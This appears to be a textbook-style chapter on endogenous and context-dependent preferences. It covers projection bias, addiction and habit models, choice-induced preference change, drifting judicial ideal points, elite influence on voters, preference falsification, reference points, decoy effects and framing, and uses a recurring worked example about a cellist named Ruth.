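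The percentages fall from left to right in each row, so the workers expected hunger to matter. But their current hunger also affected what they chose for the following week, when it would be irrelevant. If we treat 78 and 26 per cent as the true tastes of hungry and full people, and apply the formula to the percentages, α is about 0.3 for workers who were hungry when they chose and 0.4 for those who were full. These figures are rough, but it is striking that people make this mistake about something as familiar as hunger.

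Predictions about rarer changes are harder to interpret. In one study, people without kidney disease rated life on dialysis at 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. The patients may use the scale differently. Loewenstein and colleagues reply that the gap grew when researchers defined the scale more precisely, and sometimes shrank when they asked people to think about how they would adapt.

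Projection bias can make people change their plans even without present bias. As Ruth gets used to spending more, she may spend more than she planned and save less. Projection bias can also lead her to buy things she will hardly use. Suppose a games console will last 100 evenings and its price is equivalent to 120 units of utility. The console is worth 2 on the half of those evenings when she feels like playing and nothing on the rest. Its total value is therefore 100, so she shouldn't buy it. With α = 0.5, she values it at 150 when she feels like playing and at 50 when she doesn't. If she can visit the shop on any day but can't return the console, she will almost certainly buy it.

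Michael Conlin, Ted O'Donoghue and Timothy Vogelsang found in 2007 that customers who ordered winter clothing from a catalogue on colder days were more likely to return it, which fits this account.

### Cues and hidden regimes

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004) describes a person who sometimes does not choose what she thinks is best, whereas a person with projection bias does so but predicts her future preferences badly. They argue that addictive drugs interfere with the brain's predictions of pleasure, so that a cue such as a place or a smell can trigger use regardless of what the person prefers.

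Each period in their model begins in a cold mode, in which she decides how much to expose herself to cues by going out as usual, avoiding tempting situations or entering rehabilitation. This decision and her history of use determine the chance that she will enter a hot mode, in which she always uses the drug. If she stays in the cold mode, she decides rationally whether to use it. Using it makes the hot mode more likely in future, and abstaining makes it less likely.

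Suppose Ruth's phone works this way. Practising is worth 4 units to her and watching videos 1, so she loses 3 units when she enters the hot mode. Leaving the phone in the kitchen halves the chance of that, but she misses messages, which she values at 0.5. If the chance is 10 per cent, moving the phone saves her 0.15 units on average, which is less than the messages are worth, so she keeps it with her. If months of videos have raised the chance to 60 per cent, moving it saves 0.9 and is worth doing. Unlike Becker and Murphy's addict, she has a reason to restrict herself, and it gets stronger as her habit does. If the habit were a drug, a higher price would make her less willing to use it in the cold mode but would not stop her in the hot one.

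The model depends on knowing which choices are mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel rely on evidence from neuroscience to identify them, because an observer who sees only that Ruth watched videos can't tell which mode she was in.

Statisticians can estimate such hidden states with a method that James Hamilton introduced to economics in 1989 to study American output. In his model, the economy switches at random between one regime in which output grows by about 1.2 per cent a quarter and another in which it shrinks by about 0.4 per cent. The analyst estimates the probability of each unobserved regime from the growth figures and updates it every quarter.

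We can use the same method for Ruth's evenings. Suppose she practises on 80 per cent of evenings in a focused regime and 30 per cent in a restless one, and each evening has a 90 per cent chance of staying in the previous evening's regime. If both regimes are equally likely at first, she has a 55 per cent chance of practising on the first evening. If she watches videos on the first two evenings, the probability that she was in the restless regime on the second is 90 per cent, and her chance of practising on the third is 39 per cent.

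A habit could produce a similar record, since in both cases Ruth is more likely to watch videos after an evening spent watching them. But watching them one evening causes her to watch them later only if she has a habit. An experimenter could test for this by paying her to practise for a month and then ending the payments. If she has a habit, some of the effect should last. If she only switches between regimes that her behaviour can't influence, she should return to her old pattern as soon as the payments end.

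### Paying people to use their phones less

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment of this kind, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers for 12 weeks. They offered a randomly chosen group about $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one three-week period. Separately, they gave a random group a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps, without paying them to use it.

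The payments reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used these apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that for 12 minutes less. A fading habit stock would produce this pattern. But some people may also have learned that they did not miss the apps, or deleted them and not bothered to reinstall them, and the time pattern alone can't distinguish these explanations from a change in taste.

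The experiment also tested foresight, because participants learned about the payments three weeks in advance. A rational addict would have cut down at once, to make the later reduction easier. Participants cut down much less than full foresight would imply, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song conclude that people pay little attention to how their habits form.

People who received the limit-setting tool used the apps for 22 fewer minutes a day (16 per cent less) over the 12 weeks. Rational addiction can't easily explain this, since nobody paid them to set limits. Participants also tended to underestimate how much they would use their phones, which suggests that they were only partly aware of their self-control problems. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used all these results to estimate a model with both habits and temptation, which attributes 31 per cent of social media use to self-control problems.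 The changes in minutes come from comparing randomly assigned groups, but the 31 per cent also depends on the model being roughly right and applies to people who volunteered for a study of their phone use.

### Does choosing change what people like?

In all these models, Ruth's tastes change because of what she consumes or the state she is in. Psychologists have also asked whether the act of choosing something makes people like it more. In Jack Brehm's original 1956 experiment, women rated household appliances, chose one of two as a gift and then rated them all again. They rated the appliance they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. Brehm attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having given up something attractive, which people reduce by changing their opinion of it.

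Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that this design can find a change where there is none. Suppose Ruth and many other cellists each like one of two pieces better by one point but give both the same rating because ratings are imprecise. Each cellist picks the piece she prefers 80 per cent of the time. If the second ratings are accurate on average, the chosen piece will be ahead by an average of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The choices reflect a difference that the first ratings missed.

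Chen and Risen tested this by having some participants rank the items twice before making any choice. The items these participants later chose had already risen between the two rankings, so the choice could not have caused the rise.

Later experiments avoid the problem in several ways. Some measure how much ratings change when people choose after both ratings, and subtract this from the change when people choose after the first rating but before the second. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan (2010) instead made sure that the choice could not reveal existing preferences. They told participants to choose between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen too briefly to see, but showed them meaningless strings of characters. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen. The ratings did not rise when a computer made the choice.

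A 2021 meta-analysis by Hadar Enisman and colleagues, restricted to studies that correct for Chen and Risen's objection, found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Choosing therefore probably does change preferences, though the classic experiments were poor evidence for it. The change may also last. Sharot and colleagues reported in 2012 that participants still gave higher ratings to holiday destinations they had chosen two and a half to three years earlier. But those choices were hypothetical, and higher ratings do not show that anyone would have booked a different holiday.

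## Political preferences that move, are led or are hidden

The holiday experiments followed people for up to three years. Judges and legislators often vote for decades on questions that matter to them, and political scientists have searched their voting records for changes in preferences. Political scientists have also studied whether politicians can change what voters want, and why people may publicly state preferences that differ from the ones they privately hold.

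### Inferring a position from votes

A spatial model places policies on a line, for example from liberal on the left to conservative on the right. Each person has an ideal point θ, the position she likes best. Her utility from a policy at x is −(θ − x)², so she likes a policy less the further it is from θ.

Suppose a judge can affirm a lower court's decision, which puts policy at x_A, or reverse it, which puts policy at x_R. Her utility from reversing minus her utility from affirming simplifies to

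b(θ − m), where b = 2(x_R − x_A) and m is the midpoint between the two policies.

Without noise, she would always vote for the nearer policy. As in other random utility models, researchers add a random shock, usually drawn from a normal or logistic distribution. If reversing gives a policy at 0.5, the alternative is at −0.5, and the shock is normal with a variance of 1, a judge at 0 votes to reverse half the time, a judge at 0.5 does so 84 per cent of the time, and a judge at 1 does so 98 per cent of the time. If the policies are at −0.1 and 0.1 instead, the judge at 0.5 votes to reverse only 58 per cent of the time, because she has less at stake.

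The analyst sees only the votes and must estimate every θ, m and b from them. Unanimous cases don't help, since they contain no information about how the judges differ. The scale is also arbitrary, because doubling every position and halving every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does swapping left and right. The analyst therefore has to fix the scale by assumption, for instance by placing a well-known conservative on the right.

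### Judges who drift

Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, let ideal points change over time. They used 29 justices' votes in 3,450 non-unanimous cases that the US Supreme Court decided between 1953 and 1999. In their model, a justice's ideal point θ_t in each term is her ideal point in the previous term plus a random step. The steps have a mean of zero and a variance that Martin and Quinn choose in advance. Justices would never move if the variance were zero, while a very large variance would make each term's position independent of the last.

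They set the variance at 0.1 for every justice except William Douglas. A justice therefore typically moves about 0.3 from one term to the next and about 1 over ten terms, which is roughly the distance between Sandra Day O'Connor and David Souter when the model keeps each justice's position constant. They gave Douglas a variance of 0.001 because he had extreme views and heard few cases late in his career.

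This choice affects how heavily the model weights a single term's votes. Suppose we know that a justice was at 1 last term, and this term's votes alone put her at 0, with an error variance of 0.1.

| Assumed variance of each step | Estimate for this term |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 |

An analyst who assumes that judges' preferences hardly change will find little change. Martin and Quinn checked for this and found that several justices still showed clear trends when the parameter for assumed change was set to 0.01, although the trends mostly flattened out near 0.001.

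The most striking case is Harry Blackmun, whom Richard Nixon appointed in 1970. He started well to the right of centre and retired well to the left. By 1980, the estimated probability that he was to the right of where he began was 0.00. For Potter Stewart, who showed no clear trend, the same probability was 0.14 after two decades. The version of the model with fixed ideal points puts Blackmun at −0.04, close to the centre, which doesn't match his position at either the start or the end of his career.

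Allowing justices' preferences to change over time improves predictions only slightly overall. The dynamic model correctly classifies 76 per cent of votes, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed version and 63 per cent for always guessing "reverse", so an analyst who only wants to predict votes could reasonably use the fixed version.

### A changing judge or a changing docket?

The utility difference depends on θ − m, so votes show only where a justice stands relative to the cases. If the midpoint of every case moves one unit to the left while the justices stay still, they will vote exactly as if they had all moved one unit to the right. The model distinguishes the two possibilities only by assuming that justices move slowly and that cases come from the same distribution every term.

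In 1998, Lee Epstein and colleagues tried to correct for changes in the docket by subtracting the median justice's change from each justice's score every term. They found that nine of 16 justices had changed, including Earl Warren, Tom Clark and Lewis Powell, but not Thurgood Marshall or William Brennan. Martin and Quinn found the opposite for all five of these named justices. Conclusions about who changed evidently depend on how the analyst treats the docket.

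Blackmun's drift is harder to explain this way, because he moved relative to colleagues who heard the same cases. But he could appear to drift without changing his mind if the Court started to hear cases about a different issue, on which he was already more liberal.

Michael Bailey addressed this problem in 2007 by adding bridging observations, which show what someone thinks about a case from another time or institution. Suppose a justice writes in 1990 that the Court wrongly decided a case in 1970. The midpoint of that case has not moved, so her remark helps to place her on the same scale as the justices who voted on it. Presidents and members of Congress also take public positions on Supreme Court cases, so researchers can compare them with the justices. In 2008, Daniel Ho and Kevin Quinn used editorials about cases to put newspapers and justices on one scale. Bridging observations work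 only if the stated position is sincere and the old case still raises the same question, which is doubtful for a case that later became a political symbol.

Even a perfect correction would not show why a justice moved. Martin and Quinn note that their estimates are true ideal points only if justices vote sincerely. A strategic justice's estimated position may change just because she has new colleagues to bargain with.

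### Parties that move the voters

In Anthony Downs's 1957 model, the best-known spatial model of elections, voters' ideal points are fixed and parties move towards them. Suppose five voters have ideal points at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and each votes for the nearer of two parties. A party at 5 beats a party at 7 by three votes to two, so a party that wants to win has to move to the middle.

Patrick Dunleavy and Hugh Ward objected in 1981 that a party in government can also move the voters. For example, a government that sells public housing to its tenants gives them a homeowner's interest in taxes and house prices. If the party at 7 can shift the middle voter from 5 to 6.5, it wins by three votes to two without changing its policy. Its rival could then win by moving to 6.5, but policy would still be 1.5 units closer to what the first party wanted.

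Voters may also adopt a party's position because they trust its judgement. Gerber and Jackson (1993), in *Endogenous Preferences and the Study of Institutions*, propose a Bayesian model of preferences that adapt. In a simple version, a voter is unsure which policy is best and treats her party's position as evidence. If her own estimate is 4, her party moves to 8, and she gives her estimate three times as much weight as the party's position, her new ideal point is 5.

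Gerber and Jackson found that the relationship between party loyalty and opinions on civil rights changed between 1956 and 1964, when the major parties changed their positions. They found the same for the Vietnam War between 1968 and 1972. We would expect this whether voters changed their opinions to follow their parties or kept their opinions and switched to the party that now agreed with them.

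### Letters from legislators

An experiment can rule out this kind of switching. *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler, 2017) reports an experiment with eight Democratic state legislators from one Midwestern state. Broockman and Butler first surveyed constituents by telephone about four issues on which their legislator was likely to have little public support. The legislators then sent official letters taking a position on an issue, such as the minimum wage or marijuana, on which the recipient had disagreed with them or had no opinion. Broockman and Butler chose the recipients and the issues at random. A week after the letters arrived, they ran a second survey that appeared unrelated to the letters.

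The first study involved one legislator and 1,146 constituents, of whom 395 answered the second survey. People who had been sent a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the legislator's position than people who had not. Those who had opposed his positions were also more likely to approve of him afterwards, though this may be because they liked getting a letter.

Everyone in the second study therefore received a letter. Seven legislators wrote to constituents about 17 issues, and the control letter took no position on any of them. Some of the other letters gave only a brief, general justification, such as that a state pension plan would benefit many residents, while others argued in detail. The table compares each type with the control letter.

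| | Brief justification | Extensive justification |
|---|---|---|
| Could identify the legislator's position | +11 percentage points | +14 percentage points |
| Agreement with the position (0 to 1) | +0.039 | +0.022 (not significant) |
| Approval among those who had disagreed (0 to 1) | +0.014 (not significant) | +0.016 (not significant) |

Broockman and Butler found no sign that the longer letters worked better, as they should have if people needed persuading. Legislators also did not lose approval by telling constituents that they disagreed with them. The results rule out an average fall of more than about 0.03 on the approval scale.

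The average effects on agreement were small, though the effect on people who read the letters was probably larger. But the study measured opinions after only a week, and no opponent wrote to the same people to argue the other side. Only 20 per cent of the control group in the second study had heard of their legislator, so many constituents had little reason to like or trust that particular legislator.

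It is also unclear whether the letters changed what people wanted. A constituent might have wanted a secure retirement all along and taken her legislator's word that the pension plan would provide it. Stigler and Becker could describe this as new information acting on fixed tastes, as they did with advertising. Either way, a poll taken after the letters would show more support for the legislator's position, and someone who saw only that poll might conclude that the legislator was following public opinion.

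### Preferences people hide

A person may also change what she tells others without changing her mind. Timur Kuran called this preference falsification and used it to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) recounts that the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately expected the Shah to stay in power.

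Kuran's model has two layers. A person's private preference x, between 0 and 1, is the position she would take in a secret ballot, where 0 is the government's position and 1 is the opposition's. Her public preference y is the one she declares. She chooses y to maximise

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x).

R is her reputational utility, which is higher when more people publicly support the side she declares for. N is the utility she gets from being true to herself, and it falls as y moves away from x. Kuran called N integrity in 1989 and later expressive utility. The model leaves out her utility from the outcome itself because one person has almost no influence on who governs.

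Suppose the ten members of Ruth's orchestra must each publicly back the conductor (0) or call for him to go (1). Let R be the share of the orchestra on the same side as a player, and let N be 1 minus the distance between the player's private preference x and public choice y. Ruth's x is 0.8. If a share S of the players is calling for him to go, R + N gives her (1 − S) + 0.2 for backing him and S + 0.8 for joining the call. The two are equal when S is 20 per cent, which is her threshold. In this example, a player's threshold is 1 − x.

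Mark Granovetter (1978) had already used thresholds to explain riots. He defined a person's threshold as the proportion of the group she would have to see join before she joined, and called people with a threshold of zero "instigators". Kuran later used a ten-person example to show how much one person's threshold can affect the outcome, and we can apply his numbers to the orchestra.

| Player | 1 | 2 (Ruth) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
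|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold before (%) | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
| Threshold after (%) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

At first, only player 1 calls for the conductor to go. That is 10 per cent of the players, but Ruth and player 3 both need 20 per cent before they join, so nobody else does. Then a bad rehearsal moves Ruth's private preference from 0.8 to 0.9, and her threshold falls to 10 per cent. She joins, and the total of 20 per cent brings in player 3. The new total of 30 per cent brings in player 4, and so on until nine of the ten players are calling for him to go and only player 10 still supports him.

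If player 3's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the revolt would have stopped with Ruth, at 20 per cent. An observer who knew the average level of discontent, or even nine of the ten thresholds, could easily predict the wrong outcome.

The example depends on player 1, who is willing to act alone. If we halve the weight on integrity, even a player with x = 1 waits until 25 per cent of the orchestra has joined, so nobody starts. Kuran's 1989 model covers cases like this, in which growing private discontent can make a revolution possible but can't start one unless something also changes what people expect others to do. In one of his examples, nobody publicly opposes the government, but if people came to expect that more than 20 per cent would, the opposition would grow until it included everyone.

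This helps explain why revolts don't reliably follow hardship. Kuran cites research by David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. But the theory is hard to test on any particular revolution, because nobody measured the thresholds beforehand. Asking people afterwards doesn't help much either, since those who supported the old regime now have a reason to say they always hated it.

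Kuran's model treats private preferences as given, but hiding them may eventually change them. According to *Private Truths and Public Lies*, Living Economics' summary of his work, people who never hear a view expressed may stop thinking of it at all. Someone who falsifies her preference could therefore raise children who sincerely hold the one she pretended to have.

### Does discussion produce a shared dimension?

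The spatial model assumes that one line can represent everyone's preferences, and this assumption often fails. Suppose a town must choose between a library, a park and a pool for a vacant site, and three residents rank them as follows.

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Library | Park | Pool |
| Ben | Park | Pool | Library |
| Cara | Pool | Library | Park |

The library beats the park, the park beats the pool and the pool beats the library, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each resident's ranking is transitive.

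Duncan Black showed in 1948 that such cycles disappear if preferences are single-peaked, which means that we can arrange the options on one line so that each person likes them less the further they are from her favourite. If we order the options by cost, from park to library to pool, Ann's and Cara's preferences fit this pattern but Ben's do not, because he likes the library least. If Ben came to prefer the library to the pool, all three residents' preferences would fit, and the library would beat both alternatives even though each resident would still have a different favourite.

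List, Luskin and colleagues (2012), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether discussion has this effect. They used data from Deliberative Polls, in which a sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups and then answers the survey again. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit one line. In the example, this share rises from two-thirds to one. With three options it is never below two-thirds, because we can always put the option that the fewest people rank last in the middle, so a score of 70 per cent would show very little structure.

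List and colleagues found that participants' rankings moved closer to single-peakedness after deliberation. The increase was larger on issues that had received less public attention, and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Greater agreement about which policy was best did not fully explain it. These patterns fit the idea that participants learned what the issue was about. They could also arise if participants had no real ranking and answered the first survey carelessly, which would be easier to do on an unfamiliar issue.

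We also can't tell from a higher score where the shared line came from. If the town's briefing material had compared the options by how much exercise they provide, the line would have run from library to park to pool. Ben's and Ann's preferences already fit that line. If Cara then came to prefer the park to the library, the park would beat both alternatives. Whoever writes the briefing could therefore decide whether the town gets a library or a park without changing anyone's first choice.

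## Reference points, available options and frames

A briefing can change how people compare options without changing the options themselves. Ruth's private choices may also depend on context. They can be influenced by her reference point, which is the outcome against which she feels gains and losses, and by which other options are available. They can also be influenced by the frame, a feature of how the choice is presented that can change what she chooses but not the outcomes on offer.

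### Expectations as reference points

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979) proposes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that a loss matters more than a gain of the same size. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, combine this idea with the standard theory. If c is what a person gets and r is her reference point, her utility is

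u(c | r) = m(c) + n(c | r).

Here m is consumption utility, the value she would put on the outcome if gains and losses did not affect her, and n is gain–loss utility. She feels gains and losses separately for each kind of good, including money. In the simplest version, a gain worth x adds ηx to her utility and a loss worth x subtracts ηλx. So η is the weight she gives to gains and losses, and λ, which is above 1, is how many times more a loss counts than an equal gain.

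Suppose a concert ticket costs £80 and is worth £60 to Ruth, with η = 1 and λ = 2. The table gives her utility in pounds.

| | She expected to buy | She expected not to buy |
|---|---|---|
| She buys | 60 − 80 = −20 | −20 + 60 − 160 = −120 |
| She doesn't buy | 80 − 120 = −40 | 0 |

If she expected to go to the concert, staying at home feels like losing a ticket, so she buys. If she expected to stay at home, buying feels like losing £80, so she doesn't.

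Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the buyer's reference point is what she recently expected, and that she predicts her own behaviour correctly. She can therefore expect to follow a plan only if she would still follow it once she expected to. They call such a plan a personal equilibrium. In the example, buying and not buying are both personal equilibria at any price between £40 and £90. She buys below £40 and doesn't buy above £90, regardless of what she expected.

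If she can choose between self-consistent plans, she should choose the one that gives her the most utility. She then buys only when the ticket costs less than £60, as the standard theory predicts. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that her choice matches the standard prediction whenever the options and their outcomes are certain. Loss aversion therefore changes her choice only if she is stuck with a worse plan or faces uncertainty.

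Expecting a lower price can either raise or lower the most she will pay. Suppose she expected the ticket to be either free or far too expensive, and the actual price is in between. If she thought it had an even chance of being free, she will pay up to £50. If she thought the chance was 90 per cent, she will pay up to £58, because she had grown more attached to the idea of going. But if she was sure the ticket would be free, she will pay only up to £60, compared with £70 if she was sure it would cost £30.

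The theory also offers an explanation of the endowment effect, in which people ask more for an object they own than others will pay for it. Kőszegi and Rabin attribute this to owners expecting to keep the object, so the effect should disappear among people who expect to trade. They cite a 2003 field experiment by John List, in which experienced traders of sports cards showed a much smaller effect than beginners, and it was not statistically significant. This fits their theory, but experienced traders may simply have learned to avoid mistakes.

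The theory is harder to apply when nobody has recorded what people expected. A shopper who has thought about some shoes for weeks arrives at the shop with expectations about their price, while someone who first notices them in the window does not. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that the analyst must judge which expectations count.

The evidence for prospect theory's original findings is strong. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put Kahneman and Tversky's questions about gambles to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They replicated the results for 94 per cent of the questions, though some effects were smaller. Their study supports the finding that people treat gains and losses differently, but it didn't vary what participants expected to receive, so it doesn't test whether expectations set the reference point.

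### When another option changes the choice

In an example that goes back to Amartya Sen, a dinner guest politely declines an apple only when it is the last one in the bowl. Her choices violate contraction consistency, also called condition α, which requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any smaller menu that still contains it. They also violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, because that axiom implies condition α.

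Her politeness is a good reason for the reversal. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without knowing something beyond the choices, such as the person's aims or the norms she follows. The same reversal might be a mistake in a shopper who has no such reason.

Marketing researchers have studied a reversal of that kind called the decoy effect. In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding an option can increase the share of people who choose a similar but better one. For example, if a shop sells a cheap television and a good one, it might sell more of the good ones by adding a third model that has the same picture quality as the good one but costs more.

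This breaks regularity, the counterpart of condition α for choices with noise, which requires that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Every random utility model satisfies regularity as long as the menu does not affect the utilities or the shocks, because an option with the highest utility on a larger menu also has the highest on any smaller menu that contains it. Allowing shocks to be correlated can fix logit's problem with duplicates, but it therefore can't explain decoys.

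In 1993, Tversky and Itamar Simonson proposed a context-dependent model in which an option's value is the value of its own attributes plus a score for how it compares with each rival. The score is the option's advantages over the rival divided by the sum of its advantages and disadvantages, with disadvantages weighted more heavily. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) illustrates the underlying idea with three cars.

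| Car | Miles per gallon | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | $25,000 |
| B | 35 | $35,000 |
| C | 36 | $42,000 |

Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 when moving from A to B and $7,000 when moving from B to C, which makes B look like good value. Suppose a buyer values each mile per gallon at $980, disadvantages count double and a score of 1 is worth $1,000. When only A and B are available, A is ahead by about $210. When C is added, B scores 0.78 against C and A scores 0.44. B therefore gains $340 more than A and overtakes it, which violates condition α.

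Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer explain such reversals as an effect of attention. In their salience theory, an option's attribute stands out if its value is far from the menu average, relative to its size. If the value is a and the average is ā, a simple measure of salience is |a − ā|/(a + ā). For each option, the buyer gives full weight to the attribute that stands out more and less weight to the other.

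Suppose Ruth is buying cello strings and gives the less prominent attribute half its usual weight. A shop sells a basic set and a better one, then adds an overpriced third set that is no better than the second.

| Strings | Quality | Price | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20 | £10 | ½ × 20 − 10 = 0 | ½ × 20 − 10 = 0 |
| Better | 30 | £20 | ½ × 30 − 20 = −5 | 30 − ½ × 20 = 20 |
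| Overpriced | 30 | £30 | not sold | ½ × 30 − 30 = −15 |

At first, price stands out for both sets, so Ruth buys the basic one. Adding the overpriced set raises the average price to £20, which is the price of the better set. The better set's quality now stands out instead, so Ruth buys it. Her switch also violates condition α.

The two theories make different predictions if the shop adds £40 to the price of both original sets. The £10 price difference is now small relative to the prices, so quality stands out and salience theory predicts that Ruth will switch to the better set. In Tversky and Simonson's model, if the values are linear, only the differences between the sets affect her choice, so she still buys the same one.

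### When decoys work

Frederick, Lee and Baskin suspected that the decoy effect depended on describing products with numbers, so they tested different descriptions of the same options. The table shows the percentage of people who chose the option the decoy was meant to help.

| Option | Display | Without decoy | With decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516 | Numbers | 14 | 28 |
| 28% chance of $516 | Shaded wheel | 24 | 26 |
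| 28% chance of $33 | Numbers | 21 | 37 |
| 28% chance of $33 | Shaded wheel | 34 | 35 |
| $350 television | Quality rating | 33 | 57 |
| $350 television | Sample image | 53 | 35 |

They ran 38 studies in total. They found a significant decoy effect in four of the five comparisons that used only numbers, and in two of the five that combined numbers with pictures or descriptions. In another 27, people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute directly, and none of these showed a significant decoy effect. In one of them, adding diluted grape Kool-Aid reduced the share of people choosing the normal grape drink from 53 to 39 per cent, though the fall was not quite significant.

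Many of the 27 studies were too small to rule out a modest effect on their own. But the target's share rose in only three of the 19 studies with the most natural products. In some of the others, it fell because people chose the decoy itself, so not every fall shows that the decoy made the target less appealing. Frederick and colleagues also failed to replicate several well-known demonstrations, including one in which a decoy reportedly raised an option's share from 32 to 84 per cent.

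Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect depends on certain conditions, so failures are unsurprising in studies that don't meet them. For example, it may fail if people strongly dislike the decoy. In 2021 Trendl and colleagues met all of these conditions in a test with films and found an effect of almost exactly zero. Rath and colleagues suggest in *Asymmetric Dominance of Perceptual Decoy* that the decoys in recent failures may not have been truly worse than the target, and they developed new visual stimuli to address this. With films, it is hard to find a decoy that everybody agrees is worse in every respect.

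Biologists have reported similar effects in honeybees and slime moulds, so numbers can't be the whole explanation. But Frederick and colleagues offer a plausible reason why numbers help produce these effects in human shoppers. People can work out the price of an extra mile per gallon, but not the price of a bit more grape flavour. A theory that assumes people make such comparisons may therefore describe choices between products listed with numbers better than choices between the products themselves.

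### Choosing from a menu and a frame

An analyst can also keep the menu unchanged and record how it was presented. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) replace the choice function C(A) with c(A, f), the option a person chooses from menu A in frame f. The frame might be the order of a list, a default option, the amount of advertising for each product or a deadline.

A frame must be irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. If a matchmaker chooses a husband for a woman f from a set A of men, changing f may change the choice, but f is not a frame because changing it also changes the outcome. An analyst therefore has to judge what ought to matter before calling something a framing effect, and can't settle this from choices alone.

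Now imagine an observer who sees Ruth's choices but not the frames. For each menu, he collects everything she chooses in at least one frame. These choices look like the top options in a single complete and transitive ranking if two conditions hold:

1. Within each frame, her choices follow some ranking, which may differ between frames.
2. If she chooses x from A in some frame, and chooses y from B in some frame, and y is also in A, then in some frame she chooses x from A and B combined.

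Salant and Rubinstein also prove the converse, that any single ranking can arise from framed choices of this kind. But the ranking may not match what the chooser prefers. Suppose Ruth goes down a list of recordings and plays the first one she rates above 5, or the last one if none qualifies. If her ratings are 9, 6 and 3, she plays the 9 or the 6, depending on the order, but never the 3. The observer concludes that she is indifferent between the 9 and the 6. This predicts her choices as well as anyone can without knowing the order, but she would enjoy the evening more if the 9 always came first.

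Defaults can prevent the observer from inferring a complete ranking. Suppose three phone contracts are worth 1, 2 and 3 to Ruth, and she adds 1.5 to whichever is the default. She keeps the default when choosing between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 3, so the observer infers two ties. But she never keeps 1 when 3 is available, because even as the default it is worth only 2.5 to her. The observer can still recover a partial ranking under a weaker version of the second condition, which requires only that if Ruth chooses an option from both A and B, she sometimes chooses it from the two combined. In this example, the partial ranking shows only that 3 is better than 1.

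Advertising can hide even that much. If Ruth multiplies each product's value by its number of adverts, enough adverts can make her choose any product, so her choices tell an observer who ignores advertising nothing about what she values. An observer who counts the adverts can learn how much she values one product relative to another. For example, if two adverts for one product attract her as much as six for another, the first product is worth three times as much to her.

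Framing effects are well established, at least for some questions. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 experiment, people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the question described the outcomes as lives saved, 72 per cent chose the certain programme, compared with 22 per cent when it described the same outcomes as deaths. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a similar result for medical treatments described by survival or mortality.

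Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the disease experiment in 2014 with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. They found the effect again, but it averaged about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 in the original. Part of the effect may not be framing in Salant and Rubinstein's sense, because someone could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. The two descriptions would then give her different information about the outcome.

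### Reasons behind the rankings

Franz Dietrich and Christian List offer a general explanation of these reversals in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016). In their model, each option has a set of properties, and the context determines which properties matter to the person. She also has a fixed ranking of bundles of properties. In context K, she prefers x to y if the bundle of x's properties that matter in K ranks above the corresponding bundle for y.

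Suppose Ruth always ranks "improves my playing" above "fun", and "fun" above "tiring". Practising improves her playing and is tiring, while videos are fun.

| Context | Properties that matter | Practising | Videos | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning, diary open | Improves my playing, fun | Improves my playing | Fun | Practise |
| Evening, phone in hand | Tiring, fun | Tiring | Fun | Videos |

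Her preference between the two activities reverses, but her ranking of the properties does not.

The context can also change an option's properties. For example, an apple is the last one only if the bowl contains no others. Sen's guest may care about politeness at every meal, so we can explain her choice with the model without assuming that what matters to her has changed. This is a precise version of the reply that "the last apple" and "an apple" are different outcomes.

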